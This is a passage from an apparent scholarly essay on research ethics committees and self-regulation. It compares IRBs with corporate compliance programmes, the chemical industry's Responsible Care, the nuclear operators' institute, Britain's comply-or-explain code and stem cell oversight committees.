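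John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal procedures because of outside pressure. A school or hospital sets up the offices and procedures that outsiders expect of a respectable organisation, then keeps them away from the daily work, which they would only disrupt. The formal structure is therefore a kind of ceremony. This is the original account of decoupling, and it fails wherever the procedure regularly changes the work. It fits Hopkins before July 2001, where properly constituted boards existed but most projects passed without discussion. It fits the later system much less well, because boards blocked some studies.

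Lauren Edelman, on whom Babb draws, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague, so employers created offices and policies that displayed "a visible commitment to law", and courts came to treat these as a sign of compliance whether or not discrimination had fallen. Evidence that judges or inspectors ignored such structures and asked about results would count against this theory of symbolic compliance. Babb thinks review boards face a different kind of enforcement from equal-opportunity offices. Participants rarely sue, and federal auditors want detailed records, whereas a court may accept a gesture of good faith. OHRP suspended research at Hopkins even though the suspension letter praised the boards' "sincere commitment".

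Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) fits a system of inspections better. Power argued that auditors who cannot judge the work directly check the organisation's controls over it, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Everyone finds the result reassuring but learns little about the quality of the work. Evidence that audits routinely exposed bad judgement would weaken the theory. The Hopkins transcripts did expose bad judgement, but only because a volunteer had died and the university had recorded nearly every word.

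John Braithwaite and colleagues developed the idea of regulatory ritualism from research on nursing homes. The term describes people accepting the approved means of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal itself. Inspectors can do this as easily as the people they inspect. A scandal leads to a new rule, the rule requires a record, and the next inspection checks the record. Proof that each added rule made people safer would count against this idea, but nobody could show whether rules for review boards had that effect, because nobody was systematically measuring how well research subjects were protected.

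### The social scientists' critique

Researchers who interview and observe people had feared from the start that review would become a formality. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) quotes the sociologist Gresham Sykes, who in the 1960s reported a worry that the committees might become "a mere rubber stamp". Sykes added that "Effective responsibility cannot be equated with a signature on a piece of paper."

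Many of these researchers came under review only after the suspensions. Babb finds that nervous universities brought them in without any new rule, by reinterpreting the existing regulations and applying them to unfunded and exempt projects. Many universities had also promised the government, though no law required it, that they would apply federal rules to all their research, whoever paid for it. In an informal check of institutions that had held an older type of agreement with the government, Weil and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent had once made this promise and about 74 per cent still did. Universities had therefore chosen to impose a good part of the review that social scientists resented as federal coercion.

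In 2004 the sociologists Charles Bosk and Raymond De Vries published a well-known version of the complaint, "Bureaucracies of Mass Deception". They argued that boards did little to protect people in social research and might do more harm than good. They also thought advance review would remain, and proposed better training for board members and a better way to appeal decisions.

Kevin Haggerty, a Canadian sociologist who had served on a board for four years, thought they had conceded too much. In *Accommodating Ethical Review* (2005), he warned that compulsory training would entrench a class of officials whose careers depended on the system, and that appeals would add more legal formality. He had called this process "ethics creep", in which the bureaucracy extends to new kinds of research and demands more of all of them. He suspected that most social scientists coped by quietly evading rules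 that did not fit harmless work. He pointed out that when everyone breaks a rule, the university can choose whom to punish, and will tend to choose people with little power.

Researchers who evade review in this way are decoupling too. They conduct a different study from the one in the approved protocol, or shape the application to suit the board. Schrag writes that the anthropologist Mary Gray exaggerated the danger of asking parents' permission to study teenagers' sexual identities so that her board would not require it.

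Schrag also describes the case of Irena Grugulis, who wanted to observe work at a computer games company. Her committee at first demanded written consent from about 250 employees, every delivery person, and any barista who served coffee while she chatted with an informant. Laura Stark found that all three boards she observed considered spelling and typing errors when judging proposals. Schrag compares this to magic, as if a tidy proposal could guarantee an ethical project. Bosk argued in 2007 that review teaches researchers to think of ethics as a matter of forms, although the ethical problems of living among the people they study arise during the work and seldom concern the consent form.

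But some of Schrag's examples show boards deliberating rather than performing a ritual. Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers in prison. His board refused because it believed that prisoners could not consent freely and that the interviews might expose other people to arrest. Atran thought the board gave too little weight to preventing future bombings. Whoever was right, the board had considered the substance of the study and used its power. If such a board reaches bad conclusions, the remedy is better-informed members or less authority. Boards that reach no conclusions have a different problem, because they need a reason to deliberate.

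Schrag's strongest argument is historical. Medicine had documented abuses, including Beecher's cases and Tuskegee, before review became compulsory, but nobody has shown a comparable pattern in the social sciences, before or since. Stuart Plattner, who handled these questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of a respondent harmed by anthropological research. Schrag concedes that harm does occur. In a Chicago housing project, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh shared notes on residents' earnings with two powerful neighbours, who used them to extort money. Officials rarely hear of such injuries, so Plattner's experience is weaker evidence than it looks. It still leaves the burden of proof on those who want a full review of every interview.

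Schrag also cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of ethnographers believed that the changes their committees proposed would protect informants, while 32 per cent thought them harmful. The ethnographers were judging corrections to their own work, so they may have been biased. Even so, a committee can hardly count on researchers to cooperate in the field when it has convinced so few of them that its changes help.

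### Records, deliberation and the British comparison

Defenders of documentation can point to a case from Schrag's own essay. Gilbert Burnham, of the Johns Hopkins school of public health, led a controversial survey of deaths in Iraq after the American invasion. He had told his ethics committee that the team would not collect names, but the forms had a space for them. In wartime, a list of names might endanger respondents. The written protocol mattered because the university compared it with the forms and then suspended Burnham's right to lead research with human participants. Schrag accepts this as a success, though he cannot think of a similar one outside health research.

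Babb reports that academic volunteers are still a majority on American boards and still deliberate over the riskiest studies. It is less clear how far review turned into compliance work in other countries. Edward Dove, reviewing Babb's book for Jotwell, wrote that members "still very clearly play the central role" in the British health-service committees he had studied. He suspected that these committees had moved somewhat towards compliance work, but much less than American boards had. Dove had not set out to study this change, so his view is an informed impression.

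Dove also doubted that the story was as American as Babb made it. In his experience, full-time staff largely run Canada's boards too, and he thought the same might be true in Australia. His impressions suggest that compliance offices result from the local arrangement Congress chose in 1974. Each university runs its own board and answers for that board's mistakes, so it has a reason to hire people to protect the university. If legal compulsion alone were the cause, Britain, which has had a statute for drug trials since 2004, should have more compliance offices than Canada, where research funders' policy governs most university review.

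## Corporate ethics programmes and industry self-regulation since 1988

American companies were hiring compliance staff in the same decade as the universities, but under different pressure. Judges and prosecutors treated a company more leniently if it had an ethics programme, though no general statute required one or specified what it should contain. Meanwhile, trade associations wrote codes of conduct that no law required. Economists could compare what members promised under one such code, in the chemical industry, with pollution records for each plant, a kind of evidence that research ethics committees have never had.

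### Credit for an effective programme

In November 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges use, introduced rules for sentencing organisations. The judge sets a base fine from the gain, the loss or the seriousness of the offence, then works out a culpability score. The score starts at five points. It rises if, for example, senior managers took part, and falls by three points if the company had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. The score sets the range of multipliers applied to the base fine. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, a company without a programme faces a fine of $10 million to $20 million, and a company with one faces $4 million to $8 million.

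The Commission described such a programme in seven general steps. A company had to set standards, put senior people in charge, keep likely offenders out of positions of authority, train its staff, monitor conduct and provide a way to report crime, discipline offenders, and respond properly to any offence it found. Each company could decide how to carry out these steps. In 2004 the Commission added that companies should promote a culture that "encourages ethical conduct", and that their boards should oversee the programme.

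A 1996 decision in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, gave directors a personal reason to care about compliance programmes. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In approving a settlement of the suit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing problems to their attention. But he added that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, so a board with some kind of reporting system was fairly safe even if the system worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006. In 2019 it allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused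 a fatal listeria outbreak, because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety.

Judges have hardly ever granted the sentencing credit. The Sentencing Commission counted 11 recipients among the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the first thirty years. That figure understates the value of a programme, because a company whose programme impresses prosecutors may never reach sentencing. Prosecutors decide whether to charge a company or settle with it, how large a penalty to seek, and whether to insist on an outside monitor.

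Under the Justice Department's guidance for these decisions, first issued in 2017 and revised in September 2024, prosecutors should consider whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. To separate a working programme from a "paper program", they look at how the compliance staff's pay and rank compare with those of other departments, whether those staff have access to the company's data, and what happened to people who reported misconduct. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of a compliance concern. That question comes closer to measuring effect than anything federal inspectors routinely asked of research ethics committees, although a company could prepare for it by keeping a few abandoned deals on file.

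### Cosmetic compliance

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec pointed out that environmental, employment, securities and health-care law all reduced an organisation's liability if it could show "effective" internal compliance structures. But there was little evidence that these structures reduced misconduct, and growing evidence that they did not. Krawiec wrote that they might largely serve as window dressing.

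Krawiec's argument, like Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, depends on courts seeing a company's code and hotline but not whether employees take notice of them. If a working programme and a cosmetic one earn the same credit, the company has good reason to buy the cheaper one. Krawiec also distrusted the people who fill in the details of a vague legal standard, many of them lawyers, consultants and compliance managers who benefit when the law calls for more programmes, whether or not the programmes work. The public is then harmed both by company spending on useless procedures and by weaker penalties for companies that break the law.

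Withholding credit for compliance programmes could be worse than granting it. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that a company liable for every crime its employees commit has a reason not to look for those crimes, since an internal investigation may produce the evidence that convicts it. Credit for honest monitoring reduces that disincentive. This is a good argument for rewarding companies that find and report offences, but a weaker one for rewarding companies merely for having a compliance department.

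Another reply, Yockey (2012), accepts much of Krawiec's diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. Yockey studied enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, and concluded that it encouraged static programmes that could not keep up with changing risks of corruption. Yockey wanted regulators and companies to experiment together on better ones, an approach legal scholars call new governance. Krawiec's objection applies here too, since a regulator that works closely with a company still needs some way to tell whether the company is sincere. Credit for a programme also helps a company only to the extent that it reduces a penalty the company might face. When President Trump paused new investigations under the Act for several months in February 2025, the risk of prosecution fell, and so did the legal benefit of having an anti-bribery programme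 during that period.

Enron, an energy trader that was briefly the seventh-largest company in the United States, shows that a code of ethics may do little to constrain a company's leaders. In July 2000 its chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent employees a 64-page code that covered conflicts of interest. In 1999 and 2000 the board three times allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run private partnerships that did business with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. The directors told senior officers to check each transaction and a board committee to review them every year, but the checks were weak. An internal inquiry later found that Fastow had made more than $30 million from the partnerships, which had also helped Enron hide its debts. The company went bankrupt in December 2001.

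The directors followed the code's own procedure for granting waivers. *Medical Research Oversight From the Corporate Governance Perspective* (Saver, 2004) lists these waivers among the main puzzles about the board's conduct. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by requiring public companies to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior financial officers, to explain why if they had none, and to announce any waiver promptly. The Act did not require them to adopt a code.

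### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers better evidence than Enron, which critics could dismiss as one dishonest company. The programme covered well over a hundred firms, and the government was already collecting data on what their plants released. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted it in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent, and except near the plants, people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

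Every member of the association had to join the programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to set up procedures and employ specialists but did not specify results. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each year the firm assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody outside the firm had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

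The programme's supporters thought it could work without legal requirements. Executives might feel ashamed to lag behind their peers at the association's meetings, staff might absorb new values from the codes, and firms might learn cheap ways to cut pollution from one another. Sceptics expected polluting firms to join for the good name and then do little. Membership could also protect a company after an accident, because the company could say that it had followed the industry's accepted practice.

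King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The researchers weighted each chemical by how small a spill required an emergency report. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated

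relative emissions = a plant's actual emissions − the emissions expected of a plant of its size and type in that year.

Suppose the typical plant of a certain type cuts its emissions from 100 units to 80, and a member's plant of the same size and type cuts its own from 120 to 110. The member now pollutes less, but its relative emissions have risen from 20 to 30 because similar plants made larger cuts.

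Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were larger, were better known, concentrated on chemicals, or polluted more than similar firms. After the programme began, its members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

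This was strong evidence that members did not do better, but weaker evidence that the programme made them worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left after 1990, so this comparison had little data. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. Lenox told the paper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

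Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The comparison could make a useful programme look harmful if firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut, or a useless one look good if they joined to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. For instance, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing in Louisiana had changed. The method fails if what Dow learns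 in New Jersey also helps it to clean up in Louisiana, and the researchers used statistical checks for such problems.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so members lost the equivalent of more than three years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because in an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, they found no average effect in their main results and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in several others. They did not find that the programme reduced pollution on average in either version.

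Responsible Care did reduce accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, membership lowered the number by between 0.66 and 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method, and the higher estimate is a fall of 69 per cent. The industry's motives may explain the contrast with its record on pollution. King and Lenox argued that the firms had joined together to protect a shared reputation rather than the air or water, and a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think. But an explosion is hard to explain away and also wrecks the company's own plant, whereas people harmed by a steady release of chemicals may never trace the harm to its source.

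### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needed "informed outsiders" who could investigate firms and expose or punish them. The industry's association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, soon adopted something that looked similar. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the association announced mandatory outside certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and a certificate lasted three years. The association also had a practical reason to change the programme. Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the activities in its codes in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, so membership did less and less to distinguish a company from one that simply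 obeyed the law.

Economists compared changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions in a sample of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Certification may have had a small effect, but a dramatic improvement would probably have shown up in these samples.

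The most likely reason is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but no certificate depended on a particular level of emissions. Michael Power's theory of auditing predicts this result. Andrew King was later more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise", and listed third-party checks among the features of successful programmes. The later studies suggest that such checks need to cover results.

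The American Chemistry Council now publishes some results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, a 39 per cent reduction in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions, and nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit. It does not compare members with non-members. The members King and Lenox studied had also reduced their pollution, and only the comparison showed that non-members were reducing theirs faster.

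### When firms keep their promises

Some companies do police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to monitor itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when such promises led to better compliance.

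Sites were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Surveillance and threats both put pressure on companies, but at different times. Inspections continue after the promise, so a manager who neglects it can expect an inspector to notice, and knows that competitors face the same scrutiny. An explicit threat comes before the promise, and the company may be able to remove the threat just by promising. Short and Toffel also thought that threats could undermine managers' own sense that they ought to comply.

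The companies were not assigned at random to threats or inspections, and those that waited for a threat may have been less willing from the start. Still, the difference suggests that an industry threatened with legislation may produce a code quickly and then lose interest once the threat has passed, unless somebody keeps checking.

Sites with poor records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that sites that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. Both effects were strong at sites with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either at sites with a history of problems. Self-policing could therefore free inspectors to spend more time on bad performers, but it could not replace the inspectors.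 Short and Toffel likewise concluded that it could not replace deterrence in general.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success of self-regulation came from the nuclear power industry, which had far more to fear from its regulator. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter recommended a new safety body, and the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over one hundred interviews to describe how an industry with appalling safety practices changed under the institute's influence. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

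The institute sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, attributes its success partly to blunt language, numerical grades and follow-up. The inspectors report to the company's chief executive in person, and executives meet their peers at an annual conference where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise insurance costs. All this stays confidential, which encourages plant staff to be candid but prevents the public from judging the inspections.

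Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the institute's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The institute's staff can examine how managers run a plant as well as whether the plant meets the rules. Critics of required ethics review want this kind of tailored, expert scrutiny, and the institute provides it even though no statute requires anyone to join.

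But the institute can rely on a regulator that can close a plant. According to GAO, the NRC licenses and inspects commercial nuclear plants and can fine their owners. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored the institute's advice risked action by the NRC, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked, at worst, losing its membership of a trade association.

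It also helped that there were only a few nuclear operators and that regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could share what it knew without helping a rival take its customers. A startup that competes for investors has more to lose by sharing. Camacho reports that several new reactor companies have been reluctant to join the institute, although every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower joined in July 2026.

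The institute's contribution to safety is also harder to isolate than Responsible Care's effect on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. Rees's interviews are good evidence that the institute changed how plants were run, but they cannot be used to work out how many accidents it prevented. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported the view of William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, that a similar institute for offshore drilling should supplement strong federal regulation.

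### Britain's "comply or explain" code

British company law offers a compromise between a fixed rule and a free choice. After a run of corporate scandals, a committee under Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for company boards in 1992. It recommended, for example, that different people should serve as chair and chief executive. The London Stock Exchange required each listed company to say whether it followed the code and to give reasons for any departure, but did not require companies to follow it. Shareholders were supposed to judge the reasons. The current UK Corporate Governance Code works on the same principle.

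The code affected what companies did. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large British companies outside the financial sector from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose over the period. But companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders stock reasons with no information about their own circumstances, and some gave no reason at all. Shareholders seldom pressed for a better explanation.

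Arcot and Bruno found that companies with good reasons for departing from the code performed better than the others, including those that complied in full. Departing from the code may not have made them successful, since a well-run company may be better at explaining itself and a profitable one may find its shareholders easier to satisfy. But the finding supports the idea that a uniform rule can fit some organisations badly. It also suggests that the freedom to depart from a rule is most useful when somebody reads the reasons and can object to them. A company could similarly be allowed to go against its ethics committee's advice if it published its reasons, though the British evidence suggests that many of those reasons would be boilerplate.

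### IRBs and corporate boards

Saver's comparison of IRBs and corporate boards begins with John Mendelsohn, who was involved in two scandals. He was president of the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and sat on the audit committee of Enron's board. He had also helped to develop Erbitux, a cancer drug owned by the biotechnology company ImClone, where he was a director and shareholder. M.D. Anderson tested Erbitux on about 195 patients without telling them that its president had a large financial stake in the drug's owner. The centre's review board had allowed the trials to go ahead without requiring the consent process to mention his interest. In November 2001 Mendelsohn made about $6 million by selling a fifth of his ImClone shares. He did not run the trials himself, and he later apologised for the failure to inform the patients.

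Saver argues that this board and Enron's had similar weaknesses. Both were supposed to watch insiders on behalf of people who could not do so themselves, research participants in one case and shareholders in the other. But their members had little time and depended on those same insiders for information. Vague standards made it hard to tell whether members had done the job well, and they faced little personal liability if they had not. Social ties also made it awkward to challenge a colleague. The law required both boards, so none of these problems depends on whether a board is legally required.

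Saver examines adding more outsiders to IRBs, which the Tuskegee panels gave some reason to do, but warns against applying one solution to every IRB. Besides monitoring, corporate boards and IRBs give advice and mediate between competing interests, and making members stricter monitors may make them worse at those jobs. Researchers may consult a board less openly if they see it as a police force. Relying on outsiders alone is also risky, because most of Enron's directors were not company executives and they still approved the waivers.

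The comparison is less helpful when applied to the people each board is meant to protect. Shareholders elect directors, can sue them and can usually sell their shares if they lose confidence. Research participants do not choose the members of an IRB, and a patient who leaves a cancer trial may be giving up the only treatment on offer. Corporate directors are usually well paid, often partly in shares, while most academic members of IRBs are volunteers. But an IRB must approve each study before it begins, a power that few company directors exercise so regularly. If M.D. Anderson's IRB had refused to approve a consent form that left out Mendelsohn's stake, the researchers could not have enrolled any patients with it.

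## Committees that went beyond or outside the federal rules, 1994 to 2018

Some American organisations chose to review research even though no federal rule required it, and partly designed the procedures themselves. These organisations are a more direct test of voluntary review than the chemical industry's codes, because their committees examined individual projects and could usually stop them.

### A consulting firm's board

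Jim Ross's firm earned about $20 million a year in the early 1990s, mostly from health surveys and evaluations for federal agencies. Ross did not expect the Common Rule to affect this work. In 1994, the grants office of one NIH institute demanded an ethics review before it would award the firm a small project. Ross and a senior colleague put together a board, which approved the project, and Ross assumed the firm would then dissolve it. According to Ross's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the firm's principals kept the board in case other clients wanted a review. The board had interviewers ask people whether it was a safe time to talk.

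The board had power because the firm could not earn money from a project's work with participants until the board approved it. Divisions with nobody on the board, including some that had never sent it a project, began to ask for seats. Board members pressed for more projects to review, and the firm eventually promised to send the board all its research with human participants. The promise was voluntary, but the firm made it in a Federalwide Assurance, the agreement to follow the Common Rule that institutions must file with the government before doing federally funded research on people. Clients also pushed for review, and one federal agency would not renew the firm's largest project, an international health survey that brought in a third of its revenue, without the board's approval.

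The board's only worry about that survey was that it had no uniform written consent form. The researchers replied that most respondents could not read and that many would flee if someone read them what sounded like a legal document. This exchange produced the short spoken version and the X, which a field worker signed as witness. The Common Rule already allowed researchers to present consent information aloud before a witness, so the board could have made this change under the rule.

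Health ministries in the African countries where the firm worked asked harder questions. The ministries had their own ethics boards, and Ross told a presidential bioethics commission in 2000 that their requirements often exceeded the firm's. In the mid-2000s the firm began testing random samples of people for HIV to estimate how common infection was. It planned to collect the blood anonymously, so participants could not learn their results. Some ministries objected, and the firm changed the procedure to let participants get their results from designated clinics.

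The firm later added a syphilis test in some countries. The test gave a result almost at once, and a single dose of medicine could cure the infection, so some ministries wanted the survey teams to treat people on the spot. The researchers and the board resisted at first because the firm had never provided treatment during a survey. When the ministries insisted, the firm agreed to have ministry staff, or people it had hired to help collect the data, hand out the medicine. Ross came to think these changes improved on what the board had originally approved.

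The firm's board could have proposed both measures from the start but proposed neither. Although its flexibility made the changes easier, the committees that insisted on them were other ones, which had different priorities and had power over the research.

The board went beyond the federal rules in reviewing the court-ordered study of industrial runoff. It tried to strengthen the design, and the firm lost the contract as a result. Taking part would probably have harmed nobody, but the board still rated the risk as elevated because unsound results could deprive participants and their neighbours of proper compensation. It also feared lending credibility to a bad design that later studies might copy.

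Ross chaired the board for many years and so had reason to think well of it. The essay is more believable where it is less flattering, as in the dispute over treatment. It also describes a quarrel in 2005, when a federal agency that was not the firm's client tried to change the procedures agreed with one ministry. Backing the ministry may have been the right decision, but Ross had no time to convene the board and made it alone. The agency gave in.

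### Stem cell committees

Ross's board operated under federal rules, but those rules covered much less of the research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells, first isolated in 1998, can develop into many kinds of tissue. Obtaining them means destroying an embryo about five days old, which some people regard as killing a human being. From August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for work on lines, or self-renewing populations of cells, that already existed. Congress had separately barred federal funding for deriving new lines. Research continued with private and state money. IRBs oversaw the donation of embryos, but laboratory work on existing anonymous cells generally did not count as research on human participants, so it did not require IRB review.

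The National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, tried to fill the gap with *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005). The guidelines took as their model the limits biologists had set on their own genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. They recommended that every institution doing the research create an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee of scientists, legal and ethics experts, and members of the public. The recommendation applied whoever funded the research, on the ground that the issues were scientific and moral rather than financial.

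The guidelines required more review for research that raised harder questions. Scientists who worked only in laboratory dishes with existing anonymous stem cell lines just had to notify the committee and show where the cells came from. They needed its approval to derive a new line, to put the cells into animals, or to use cells whose donors they could identify. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including growing a human embryo for more than 14 days and breeding any animal that had received the cells. The guidelines had no legal force, so the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council urged funders and journals to ask for evidence of compliance.

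Most major American research institutions adopted the guidelines wholly or in large part, according to the National Academies (2010). King and Perrin (2014), in *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy*, note that some relied on their IRBs or animal care committees instead of creating a new committee. A university that created one could make the committee's review binding through its own policy. At Brown University, for example, the committee can approve a project, reject it or require changes.

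California made the committees compulsory for anyone seeking state funding. In 2004 its voters approved $3 billion over ten years for a state stem cell agency, which used the National Academies' guidelines as interim rules and then wrote its own. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) explains that the agency preferred performance standards, which set the required result and leave the method open. A woman who donated eggs had to understand eight essential facts about the research, as well as sign a form. Researchers could choose how to test her understanding, subject to an IRB's approval. The agency allowed less choice where it saw little reason for variation. The doctor who collected the eggs could not lead the research, and the institution had to provide free treatment for immediate complications of the procedure.

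California's example weakens the claim that a legal rule must dictate procedure, and it shows lawmakers correcting a rule that duplicated work. State law at first required an IRB to review all stem cell research, even studies without human participants. *IRBs can learn from the experiences of early SCROs* (2007) reports that from January 2007 IRBs had to review only studies with human participants. At the University of California, Los Angeles, the IRB and the stem cell committee shared an application form, and the IRB waited until the stem cell committee had found the science sound.

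Elsewhere, institutions could ignore the parts of the guidelines they disliked. The guidelines required consent from everyone whose egg or sperm had gone into a donated embryo, including anonymous sperm donors. Several states and institutions declined to adopt this rule, and in 2010 the National Academies kept it while acknowledging that it "may be widely overlooked." New York decided to pay women for the time and burden of donating eggs for research, contrary to the guidelines. As a result of these departures, a donor's protection depended on the state and the institution, though someone who thinks the original rules were too strict can call the departures sensible adaptation.

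### What the stem cell committees achieved

The National Academies credited the guidelines with "greater public confidence" in the research but gave no measurements of it. In 2013 the Stanford law professor Hank Greely called the committees a remarkable experiment in research ethics and suspected that they had prevented abuses, but suggested that existing review bodies might now take over their work. Lomax, who worked for the California agency, disagreed in *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics* and cited cases in which committees had acted to bring research into line with the agency's regulations. A few chosen cases cannot show how often the committees made a difference.

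For *Convene, represent, deliberate?*, the anthropologist Rachel Douglas-Jones interviewed 18 members of stem cell and other ethics committees in 2013 at three American institutions, one of which had no separate stem cell committee. She was not allowed to watch the committees deliberate or read their minutes. One committee still kept its members' names secret because its administrator believed there had been death threats early on. A member described a strong emphasis on "our job to protect the scientists and to keep things from going public". A lawyer on the same committee objected to its confidentiality rule because she had supposedly joined to protect the public, yet could not speak out if something frightening was going on.

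The only layperson Douglas-Jones interviewed already had two degrees from the university. The friend who recruited him had told him that the research was allowable "within bounds" and that the committee's job was to discuss the bounds. He thought the process would ideally include asking people in churches and clubs what they thought, but his committee didn't do this. Other members tried to imagine how a sceptical voter would judge their discussions. Douglas-Jones concludes that the committees' existence, more than their actions, may have taken the place of a broader argument that American society had not settled.

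If so, these committees existed partly for appearances, but their reviews were not necessarily ritual. Members who want to avoid a scandal have a reason to catch scandalous experiments, and people in the interviews worried about promises to embryo donors. But because the meetings were closed, outsiders could not tell a careful committee from an idle one. A national survey in 2007 gave them little help, since it approached 118 institutions and had only 30 participants. Only four participants answered the question about lay members, and two of those four reported having one.

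The voluntary guidelines had a clearer effect on later rules. President Obama lifted Bush's restriction in 2009, and many of the consent provisions NIH then wrote closely resembled those in the National Academies' guidelines. Several states had already used the guidelines as a template. Self-regulation gave officials a tested draft to work from, although this is easier when a government has been unable to agree on rules than when an industry is trying to avoid them.

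The committees also continued after the funding dispute ended. The University of Miami's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight Committee (ESCRO)* now follows guidelines from an international scientific society and covers embryo-like structures grown from stem cells. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* noted in 2021 that the United States still had no general federal requirement for local oversight of research on human embryos.

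### Universities that withdrew their promise

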